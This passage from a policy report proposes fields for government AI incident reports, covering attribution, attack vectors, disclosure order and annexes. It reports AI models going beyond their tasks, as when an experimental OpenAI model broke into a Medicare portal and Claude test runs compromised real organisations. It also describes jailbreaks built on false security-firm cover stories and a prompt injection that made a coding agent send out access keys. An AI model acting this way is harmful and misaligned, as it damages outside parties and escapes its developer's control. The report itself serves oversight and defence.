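Two organisations published general lists of fields for incident reports in 2025. One was CSET, whose *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* lists the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances of the event. The severity field lets an agency rank reports before it has read them all.

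The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, sets out 29 criteria under eight headings in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The criteria cover basic details such as the title, description and date of occurrence, as well as harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task. Seven are mandatory and 22 are optional, so that countries can compare incidents using a small shared core and adapt the rest to their own laws.

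A small mandatory core makes sense for a form that anyone might fill in, because a patient harmed by a diagnostic tool can describe what happened but can't name the model version. A frontier developer reporting on its own model may be the only party that knows the version, the state of the safeguards and the date of discovery. If developers can leave those fields blank, the agency may have no other way to get the information. A government that adopts the OECD's core should therefore make more of the criteria compulsory for developers than for the public, and add a field for the discovery date if its form lacks one.

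### What the developer has done, and what it wants done

The last of the basic fields is the response. It should contain:

- what the developer has stopped, changed or switched off, with the date of each step;
- what evidence it has kept, and how the recipient can get it;
- whom it has told and when, including other victims, the police and other governments;
- what it asks the recipient to do, and how soon;
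- the name and direct number of someone who can answer questions.

OpenAI's email covered some of this. The company identified the affected web address, recommended that the team responsible for the portal investigate the vulnerability and work out what changes would prevent it, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent the five-paragraph email to a public inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs about security flaws, and signed it "Best, OpenAI Security Team".

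The message arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, so a phone call could have reached somebody at any hour. Staff began validating the flaw the following Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and reported the case to the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Qubit's *Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it for nine days.

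OpenAI isn't responsible for all of that delay, since Services Australia could have passed the warning on sooner. But the wording of the email probably contributed. OpenAI presented it as notice of "a security vulnerability", and the agency's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". An agency that receives a flaw report from a stranger would first check whether the flaw exists, but in this case OpenAI's own model had already used it to break in. If the first line had read "our model broke into your server on 18 June; please tell the national cyber centre today", the staff would have had little to validate before they raised the alarm.

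The report should list everyone the developer has notified, so that an official can see whether anyone besides the victim still needs to be told. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to the inquiry in October that the company should have informed the affected parties much sooner. He said that in a later case, OpenAI notified the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. He credited the faster notice to real-time monitoring, which triggers an alarm when a model under test uses the internet unexpectedly. The improvement suggests that much of the original delay came from how OpenAI monitored its models, which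 a reporting deadline alone would not have changed.

### The Australian review

In September the Australian government asked its own agencies for a rapid review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government published 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the report and its findings, and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The public therefore doesn't know what the reviewers concluded about the email, the inbox or the nine days. Ministers did call OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" in a media release.

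Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes two recommendations on notification. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Recommendation 4 is that the government explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers that make disclosures.

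The government accepted all 18 recommendations and said it had begun to implement them. Albanese told reporters that they "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. His description is stronger than the recommendations' wording, since a government can accept a recommendation to "consider" something and then decide against it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no reporting rule or start date.

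The ministers' other announcements make a binding rule likely. They plan legislation in 2027 and a new regulator that could penalise companies that don't notify the government "rapidly". HeadTopics reports that national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how to notify the government, but that the length of the reporting period remains unclear. The standards will also have to settle when that period starts. If it starts at discovery, OpenAI would have had until some time in August to report. If it starts when the company judges the event reportable, OpenAI might have been able to argue that it was on time.

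## The threat actor: known, suspected or the model itself

When outsiders misuse a model or steal its weights, the developer may at first have only a few account names or network addresses and no idea who is behind them. The threat actor field has to accommodate whatever the developer knows at that point. It also has to cover incidents with no outsider, such as when OpenAI's own model broke into the Medicare portal.

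The question of who caused an incident can have several correct answers. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, imagines an attack on a US defence computer that comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. Her machine has been taken over by a man in Greece, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence. Lin says attribution can mean identifying the machine, the person who set the attack in motion, or the party ultimately responsible, and that the right one depends on what the reader wants to do. An engineer who wants to block the attack needs to know the machine, a prosecutor needs to know about the man in Greece, and a foreign minister wants to know whether Russia was behind him. If a developer writes only "a Russian actor", none of these readers can tell which kind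 of attribution it means.

### What the field should hold

The field needs to state the type of actor, the identifiers the developer has, the actor's apparent aim, the evidence, and how sure the developer is. The type comes first because it largely determines who should handle the report. Police can pursue a fraud ring, but national security officials should handle a case involving a foreign intelligence service.

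| Type of actor | Evidence a developer may hold | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed group | Targets that suit a government's interests, links to earlier campaigns | Criminals with AI tools can look just as skilled |
| Criminal | Payment records, extortion demands | Stolen cards and accounts point to a victim |
| Insider | Staff logins and downloads | Someone else may have used the login |
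| Customer | Contract, billing details, past use | A thief may be using the customer's account |
| Researcher | Notice of a test, or a flaw report afterwards | Attackers also claim to be testers |
| The developer's own model | Records of the whole run | A person may have told it to do what it did |

A form also needs the options "other" and "not known". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, includes commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic also warns there that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. "Highly sophisticated" is therefore very weak evidence for suspecting a state.

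Identifiers include account numbers, email addresses, payment details and network addresses, each with the dates of use. The report should also give any code name the developer uses for the group and any names other companies use. Anthropic labels groups that misuse its models "GTG", for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number. A code name lets an official connect two reports about the same group before anyone knows who its members are.

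The report should record the actor's apparent aim separately from the actor's identity, because a developer can know one without the other. A request for a ransom note suggests extortion no matter who typed it. Zeltser's *Six signals for threat attribution* lists six kinds of evidence that would serve as prompts on a form: the victim, the intent behind the targeting, the attacker's working methods, the tools, traces of identity, and the infrastructure. A developer that left four of the six blank would at least notice how weak its evidence for attribution was.

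### What a developer sees that a victim doesn't

A company that has suffered a break-in can examine its own machines to find out what the intruder opened or copied, and perhaps which address the intruder came from. It usually can't tell what the intruder was planning or who else the intruder was targeting.

If the attacker used a commercial AI model, its developer may have the attacker's instructions, the model's replies, the attacker's working hours and payment details, and the names of every target. The developer's records can connect thirty victims that have never heard of one another. But the developer cannot see what the attacker did without the model, and often cannot see inside the victims' systems.

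That makes some of its evidence weaker than it looks:

- **The model may be wrong about what happened.** In a 2025 espionage case, Anthropic found that its model Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A developer that relied on such records could report a break-in that never took place, so it should say whether the victim has confirmed it.
- **The user may be lying.** The operators in that case told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. What users say about themselves in a prompt is evidence of their cover story and little else.
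- **The account holder may be a victim.** Anthropic's 2026 account describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI service, and ran attacks on other organisations with one of them for about three weeks. A report that named the owner of that key as the threat actor would have accused the wrong company.

The form should therefore ask separately for the account holder and for the person the developer believes was using the account.

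If someone steals a model's weights, the developer is the breached company and can search its own network for traces of the thief. It cannot see how the thief uses the copy. When the actor is the developer's own model, the developer may have a record of everything the model did.

### Why "suspected" must be allowed, and what a wrong name costs

Suppose a developer suspects but cannot prove that a contractor sold its model weights to a foreign government. If the report form accepts only known actors, the developer will leave the box empty or overstate its case. If the box is empty, officials cannot compare the suspicion with intelligence that the developer will never see.

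Rep. Moran's bill avoids the problem because it accepts suspicions. S. 5601, a Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers, would also have contractors report "known or suspected" security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). In that bill, though, the suspicion is about whether an incident happened.

If developers may report suspected actors, some of the names will be wrong. Investigators then waste time on the wrong people while the real attacker carries on. A wrongly named customer may lose its account or its reputation, and wrongly naming a state can start a diplomatic quarrel.

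Attribution also has legal consequences. Eichensehr (2020) notes that the US crime of economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. In data breach lawsuits, some judges have assumed that the hackers were criminals seeking to commit fraud when deciding whether the plaintiffs faced a real risk of harm. If a developer wrongly blamed a foreign intelligence service for a theft by a fraud ring, the people whose data the ring took might find it harder to sue.

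The Cipher Brief describes hackers who pose as someone else to weaken public confidence in attribution, even when they don't expect to fool intelligence agencies.

A developer can limit these risks by making smaller claims. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a continuum of cyber threat attribution* treats attribution as a matter of degree, starting with technical traces and observed behaviour. "These eleven accounts have the same operator" is already a useful attribution. "The operator works for a government" is a further claim, and "the government is Iran's" is another. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a first report can include only those the developer can support.

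### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies have rules for wording such claims. They are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An analyst who judges how probable something is must use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
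| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance. An analyst may think it likely that a hacker works for a state after hearing one rumour about him, but can only have low confidence in that estimate.

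The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because people confuse the two. It also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider plausible alternatives, and say what new information would change their minds.

According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes did not explain the confidence language it used. After the intelligence failures of the September 11 attacks and that estimate, Congress required evaluations of whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty, and the 2007 version of the directive implemented this requirement.

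AI developers don't have to follow the directive, and a form needn't copy all of it. The form would need the seven terms, a line for confidence with reasons, and a line for the best alternative explanation. Since the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads the Super Intelligence Force, at least some federal readers would already know those terms.

Governments often fall short of this standard in public. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that the countries it studied only occasionally cited technical evidence when they blamed someone for a cyber operation, and gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few cases. Governments may have good reasons to protect their sources, but a developer has much less reason to leave this information out of a confidential report to an agency.

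### GTG-1002

The best-known attribution by an AI developer is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025. The company reported that someone had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days, banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities.

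In its web post, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group. In the longer report it published alongside the post, Anthropic states this as fact, without giving a confidence level, and labels the group GTG-1002.

Neither document explains how Anthropic reached that conclusion, contains indicators of compromise, or discusses who else the attackers might have been. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted the missing explanation and reported that China rejected the claim. SC Media (2025) added that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution, but cautioned that this didn't make it wrong.

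Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the evidence in an interview reported in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the targets matched what he would expect China's Ministry of State Security to want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

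The overlap with earlier groups is probably the strongest evidence, but outsiders cannot check it without the details. The working hours are weak evidence because many people keep office hours and an impostor could imitate them.

Outside researchers complained mainly about missing details. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his LinkedIn followers that the report had no indicators of compromise or anything else defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often humans had intervened and where the model had failed. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes a harsher critic, the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt".

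In reply to the first complaint, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to release them publicly. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help targeted companies that didn't receive the indicators, and it doesn't address the attribution, which Anthropic could have explained in more detail without helping other attackers.

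Even if Anthropic named the right culprit, the motive is open to argument. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd for a Chinese state group to use a prominent American model when it had private ones, and suggested that the hackers instead wanted Washington to notice them.

The phrase "high confidence" also shows why the directive keeps its two scales separate. heise online reported that the Chinese government was "highly likely" to have funded the group, which turned a statement about the strength of the evidence into a probability that Anthropic had not given. Anthropic had also given a single level of confidence for three claims: that the accounts belonged to one group, that a state sponsored it, and that the state was China.

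In September 2026 Anthropic mentioned the campaign again and called it "suspected state-sponsored". That may just be house style, since the company uses "suspected" for state groups elsewhere in the same document. But Directive 203 requires analysts to explain when a judgement has changed, and without such an explanation a reader can't tell whether Anthropic became less sure in those ten months.

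Anthropic words its attribution of a Russian espionage group better in that document. It writes that the attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking operation. It also gives one operator's online handle and language, and the case study has a section for indicators of compromise.

Anthropic may have told the authorities far more about GTG-1002 in private, though the state laws wouldn't have required it.

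### When there is no human attacker

No outsider chose the target in the Medicare case or when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer may therefore be tempted to write "none" or the model's name in the threat actor field.

The case for naming the model as the threat actor is that it describes what happened. The recipient learns that there is nobody to arrest, that the developer may be able to end the danger by stopping the model, and that other copies could do the same thing. If the form accepted only people and organisations, researchers who later counted threat actors would find blank entries for the first intrusions by AI agents. Some lawmakers already describe models as actors. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, Rep. Ted Lieu says that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention.

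Critics object that "threat actor" suggests an independent enemy and so makes the developer look like another victim. McKerchar (2026), in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called the Hugging Face breach more of a "containment story" than an attacker story. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs, which found three in which Claude had compromised real organisations. On this view, the important fact is that the developer failed to keep its model inside the test. Lin offers some support for this view, writing that attribution usually becomes a concern only after investigators decide that someone intended harm. A model looking for statistics on skin medicines may not have intended any.

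Politicians in both US parties have sided with the critics on responsibility. Clayton holds the developer responsible however autonomous its product is. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make a similar rule law, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Hawley has argued that companies shouldn't be able to say their products might get out of control and still avoid responsibility for the harm.

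Most of this disagreement disappears if the form has separate entries for the system that acted and the company behind it. Lin's distinction between the machine and the responsible party suggests the same separation. The table below shows this form filled in for GTG-1002, the Medicare portal and the invented case in which stolen model weights led to an attack on a hospital.

| Entry | GTG-1002 | Medicare portal | Hospital attack |
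|---|---|---|---|
| Acting system | Claude, through Claude Code | Experimental OpenAI model | Stolen copy of the model |
| Who set the task | The group's operators | OpenAI | The criminal who bought the copy |
| Was the intrusion part of the task? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who ran the system | Anthropic hosted the model, and the group ran the tools around it | OpenAI | The criminal |
| Who developed the model | Anthropic | OpenAI | The reporting company |
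| Hostile outsider | Suspected Chinese state-sponsored group | None | The contractor and the buyer |

The difference between the fourth and fifth entries can matter legally. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An official can't apply either test to a report that attributes the incident only to the AI.

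Developers' lawyers would resist a box marked "responsible company", since filling it in could look like an admission. Asking who ran the system and who trained it avoids this, because both are matters of fact and a court can decide liability later. The third row also needs care, because a company has an interest in describing an intrusion as something the model did unasked. The developer should therefore attach the instructions the model received.

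### A weak entry and an adequate one

Suppose a developer finds nine accounts using its model to probe the billing systems of four water utilities. A weak entry might read:

> "A sophisticated state-sponsored threat actor misused our model. We have high confidence in this attribution and have banned the accounts."

It doesn't identify the state or the accounts, and it gives no reason for the confidence. The official who receives it can't warn a utility or pass anything useful to the police. An adequate entry for the same case would take perhaps an hour longer to write:

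| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type of actor | Criminal group, suspected. Name not known. |
| Acting system | Our public model, hosted by us. Version number attached. |
| Who set the task | The users of the nine accounts. The intrusion was what they asked for. |
| Company behind the system | We trained the model and ran it. |
| Identifiers | Account numbers, payment details and network addresses attached, with dates. One account belongs to a dental practice whose key was probably stolen. Please treat the practice as a victim. |
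| Apparent aim | Extortion. Two users asked for draft ransom notes. |
| Likelihood | It is very likely that one group controls all nine accounts. It is likely that the group is criminal. |
| Confidence | High for the first judgement, because the accounts share addresses and payment cards. Low for the second, because it rests on prompts that the users could have written to mislead us. |
| Best alternative | A state-backed group posing as criminals. |
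| What would change our view | An extortion demand to a utility, or a match between these addresses and a known group. |
| What we cannot see | The utilities' systems. We don't know whether any intrusion succeeded. Please ask all four to check their logs for the attached addresses today. |

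## Attack vectors and system vulnerabilities

The report should describe the attack vector and any vulnerability that made the attack possible, because engineers at the affected organizations need both to prevent another one. The description should be detailed enough for an engineer at another company to work out whether the same thing could happen there. "Attackers exploited our model" is too vague for that, but step-by-step instructions contain more than a defender needs and would be dangerous if they leaked.

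### The main routes

| Route | What happens | What other companies need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse | The general type of request, and whether it works on other models |
| Prompt injection | Instructions planted in a document, web page or email divert a model that reads it | The type of material, and what the model was able to do once diverted |
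| Poisoned data or software | Someone tampers with training data, or with a software package that the developer or model uses | The dataset or package, and its version |
| Stolen credentials | Someone logs in with another person's password or key | Where the credential leaked from, and whether it still works |
| Weight theft | Someone copies the model's weights | How the thief reached them, and where the copy may be running |
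| Misconfigured tool access | The model can use tools, files or networks that its task doesn't require | The setting, and whether it is the default |
| Ordinary software flaw | A bug in a server, website or code library lets an intruder in | The product, its version and whether a fix exists |

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection because both usually work through text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The GTG-1002 operators were jailbreaking Claude when they told it they worked for legitimate security firms. In prompt injection, the user is usually a victim, and the attacker is whoever planted the malicious text. A developer that mistakes an injection for a jailbreak may ban the victim's account and report them as the threat actor.

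Some older terms hide the difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a standard way to describe AI security incidents, uses the established category of "evasion", in which an attacker tampers with a model's input to change its output. Both kinds of attack would fit that description. Its category of "model stealing" is also broad, since it covers any copying of a model without the owner's consent. An attacker can imitate a model by collecting large numbers of its answers, without access to the weights. Limits on use might stop that, but they wouldn't stop a contractor from copying the weights onto a storage drive, so the report should state which kind of copying took place.

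Attacks often combine several routes. For example, hidden instructions in an email can do far more harm if the model can run commands on a server with an old, unpatched flaw than if it can only draft a reply. The report should therefore list the steps of the attack in order and state whether each one involved the developer's systems, a customer's or someone else's, so that the recipient can tell which company has to fix what.

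### Why free text is hard to compare

Three developers might describe the same kind of attack as "a manipulated document", "indirect prompt injection" and "a supply-chain compromise". An official who searches the reports for one of these phrases will find only one case and may conclude that the attack was isolated.

On 9 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a more detailed form for reporting ordinary cyber incidents. It asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider, among other things. Its questions about what the attacker did use the terms of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), this lets CISA compare reports more easily and connect incidents that might otherwise look unrelated. For now, only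 federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Most of the comparisons will therefore depend on voluntary reports.

ATT&CK comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that also runs several related vocabularies:

- **CVE numbers** identify individual flaws, normally in a named product. The system dates from 1999. CVE-2023-25661, for example, is a flaw related to TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models.
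- **CWE** is a list of types of weakness, so that analysts can group flaws in different products that have the same underlying error.
- **ATLAS** is a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. It has entries for methods such as prompt injection and the poisoning of training data.

A report can use several of these at once. The ATLAS term would describe how the attacker misled the model, and a CVE number would identify the flaw in the server that the model then broke into. If the model is itself the intruder and the target is an ordinary website, as at the Medicare portal, ATT&CK will probably fit better than ATLAS.

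Fixed terms also have drawbacks. An engineer who must choose from a list may pick a term that is close but wrong, and a new method won't be on the list. The form should therefore require a standard term where one fits, offer "none of these", and include a free-text field.

### What the existing formats leave out

Bieringer and colleagues argue that neither standard security formats nor general AI incident databases can properly describe an attack on an AI system.

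Their first complaint is that the security formats suit software, which people can share and examine. Whether an attack on a model works may depend on the model's architecture, weights and training settings, which may also be the developer's most valuable secrets. Their second complaint is that CVE records flaws found in real products. Researchers already know many of the weaknesses of AI models, but often don't know whether anyone is exploiting them in practice. An AI security report would therefore add most by describing the exploit and its circumstances.

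Most AI incident databases mix security incidents with ethical failures and criminal uses of AI, and rely on press reports and research papers, which seldom contain the technical details. The team compared nine collections in June 2024 and judged that only one, with 32 incidents, focused on AI security.

Bieringer and colleagues propose collecting more information about a system's intended purpose, its suppliers and the security measures already in place. They also want each report to specify whether the attack affected only the model or the larger system around it. That would be useful in a government report, because a developer may need months to retrain a model but can often change a setting in the surrounding system in an afternoon. They leave the question of what to call each attack to future research and suggest ATLAS as a practical framework in the meantime. They also acknowledge that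 reviewing and labelling a growing number of reports could take a lot of work and would need a governing body like the one CVE has.

In March 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation, began publishing TS 104 158, a three-part standard for AI incident reports. Part 1, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), specifies a very small record, like a directory entry, that helps separate databases find one another. It lists the type, name, address, contact and terms of access for a source of incident information. Part 2, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026), specifies the incident record itself, which follows the OECD's model.

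The record in Part 2 has 30 fields, most of them optional. They include the date the incident first occurred, the product, the severity, the type of harm, the system's level of autonomy and whether the harm was intentional. None is named for the attack vector, the vulnerability or the safeguards. A developer that used only this record would probably have to put the route of an attack into the general description, and officials searching for similar cases would again have to compare free text. Part 3 is titled "Security Container", which suggests that those fields belong there. ETSI explains that people working on AI safety and people working on AI security need different information. A developer's incident report has to serve both, so a government that adopts the standard should require the security part as well as the common record.

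### The nearest model in cyber law

The most detailed American list for this field is in the rules for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), the 2022 law with the 72-hour deadline, but the rules aren't final. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finishing them. It sent its final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still open on 11 November. National Law Review's legal briefing *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

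The current public text is therefore the proposal, CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), which would require a company to provide each item to the extent it is available and applicable.

| Subject | Proposed text | What an AI developer could give |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | "any vulnerabilities exploited", with "the specific products or technologies and versions" | The model version, and any flawed software with its version |
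| Defences | "security defenses in place", including those that detected or limited the incident | The classifiers, sandbox and monitoring that were running |
| Techniques | How the attacker gained "initial access", obtained greater privileges and moved between systems | How the attacker reached the model, and how the model or its user reached the victim |
| Traces | Indicators of compromise, and a copy of any malicious software | Network addresses, and any document that carried hidden instructions |
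| Actors | "Any identifying information" for each actor the company reasonably believes responsible | The account holder and the suspected user, as separate entries |

The final rule may be shorter, but it must cover four subjects. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, directs CISA to require "a description of the vulnerabilities exploited and the security defenses that were in place", as well as the attackers' techniques and identifying information about the actors. It does not list indicators of compromise, malicious software or product versions, so the final rule could leave them out.

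CIRCIA covers the defences that were in place during an incident, including any that worked, whereas Rep. Moran's bill covers safeguards that failed. CISA expects the broader information to show which defences are effective at stopping incidents, something that reports of failures alone can't show. CIRCIA also requires a company to identify actors it "reasonably" believes responsible, so the company could leave out a hunch about a contractor that Moran's bill would require it to report. An AI incident form could combine CIRCIA's wording on defences with Moran's on suspects.

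The list also needs adapting, because CIRCIA requires the company that experiences an incident to report it. When a model breaks into another company's server, that company is the victim, and it may never learn that an AI model was involved. The developer may not know what product the victim was running. In its report, the developer should cover both its own side of the attack and the victim's as far as it can, and identify which facts about the victim's systems it inferred from the model's logs.

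Companies have objected to the length of CIRCIA's list. A law firm's alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), records their concern that the proposal would collect sensitive information from victims.

### When nobody has fixed the flaw

This concern is strongest when a report describes a vulnerability that still exists. An agency that collects hundreds of such reports becomes a target itself, because anyone who stole them would learn which systems to attack next.

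The U.S. Code partly addresses this for reports filed under CIRCIA. CISA must protect them at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, the middle of three levels. It must also develop principles on when and how officials may share information about security vulnerabilities, in line with industry practice and international standards.

But the same law requires CISA to make each report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. Once the final rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a company's report of a cyber incident must also pass it to CISA within 24 hours. If Moran's bill also became law, an AI developer's report of a break-in could go from the Secretary of Commerce to CISA and on to other agencies in two days. Few software companies could fix a serious flaw in that time. In Illinois, the report would go to two offices from the start.

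A developer can limit the danger by splitting its report into a summary and a restricted technical annex. The summary would explain what happened, classify it in standard terms, and say who is at risk and what they can do now. It should be safe for every office that might receive it. The annex would contain the details that could help an attacker, and the developer would send it through a secure channel to named people. The summary would state that the annex exists and who holds it. The four items in the state laws don't include an annex, so the developer would have to arrange one with the receiving office.

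The type of weakness determines what belongs in the annex. For a software flaw, the sensitive facts are usually the product, the version and the flaw's location in the code. For a jailbreak, they are the exact words of the prompt, since it is widely known that people can jailbreak models. Bieringer and colleagues want some reports to be detailed enough for a reader to reproduce the incident, and that level of detail should nearly always go in the annex.

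Indicators of compromise can usually be shared immediately, because an attacker's network address, for example, reveals little about the flaw the attacker exploited. Under CIRCIA, CISA must quickly share anonymised indicators and defensive measures when a report indicates a continuing threat.

A developer might be tempted to hide embarrassing facts, like its own carelessness, in the annex by calling them sensitive. One safeguard is to give every item in the annex a release condition, such as "when the owner publishes a fix". Anything without a plausible condition belongs in the summary.

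### Whom to tell first

The flaw may be in another company's software, and reporting it to government doesn't fix it. The standard procedure among security researchers is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the owner privately and allows time for a fix, and then both publish the details, often with a CVE number. If the owner doesn't answer, or if many products contain the same code, a national cyber agency can act as a go-between.

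Coordinated disclosure can take weeks or months, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for an incident report. The developer should meet the deadline with whatever it can safely include and tell the owner separately. It shouldn't wait for the fix, and it shouldn't assume that the government will pass the warning on. A sensible order would be:

1. **Anyone in immediate danger, and the emergency services.** California's 24-hour rule for imminent risks to life applies here, whether or not a fix exists.
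2. **The owner of the flawed software, and any victim that is still exposed.** They should hear on the day the developer recognises the flaw, because they are the ones who can close it. At the Medicare portal, Services Australia was both owner and victim.
3. **The government body**, within its deadline. The report should give the time at which the developer told the owner.
4. **Other users of the software.** They can normally wait for the fix, since an early warning also reaches attackers who didn't know about the flaw.

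The last step changes if attackers are already using the flaw widely. Secrecy then mainly spares users worry, when they would be safer knowing about the flaw and switching the product off. The developer, the owner and the cyber agency should decide together whether to tell users, because the developer may have seen only one attack.

If volunteers maintain the software, the developer should use the project's private security contact, because a message on its public discussion page would reveal the vulnerability to everyone at once.

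### A weak entry and an adequate one

Suppose a programmer at a small company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on a person's behalf. The agent reads a public document with hidden instructions in it and sends the company's access keys to a stranger. A weak entry might read:

> "Attackers used a sophisticated prompt injection attack against a customer. We have resolved the issue."

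The term is right, but the recipient can't tell what the agent read, what it was able to do or whether other products have the same weakness. "Resolved" could mean that the developer has fixed the model or that it has closed the customer's support ticket. An adequate entry would use both parts of the report:

| Entry | Summary | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Indirect prompt injection. The agent read a public document that contained hidden instructions, then sent access keys to an outside server. | The document and the log of the agent's run |
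| Weakness in the model | The model treated text in the document as an instruction. Other companies' models may do the same. | Model version and test results |
| Software flaw | An add-on from another company let the agent send data without the programmer's approval. No fix yet, and no CVE number. | The add-on's name and version, and the location of the flaw |
| Access settings | The agent could read keys that it didn't need for the task. This is the default setting. | None |
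| Indicators | The outside server's address and the document's file signature. Please share these now. | None |
| Known use | One customer confirmed. We are checking other customers' logs for the same document. | Customer's name and contact |
| What others can do today | Remove stored keys from any computer where a coding agent runs, and replace keys that an agent may have read. | None |
| Who knows | We told the customer and the add-on's owner on 3 March, the day we found the attack. The owner has confirmed the flaw. | The owner's security contact |
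| Release of the annex | The add-on's details can move to the summary when the owner publishes a fix. We will review this on 17 March, or sooner if we find more victims. | None |

Companies can follow the advice to remove stored keys without knowing which add-on is affected, so the government can send it to thousands of them before the fix is ready. If the developer finds a second victim, it should call the add-on's owner and the receiving office that day to discuss naming the add-on early.

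## Safeguard failures

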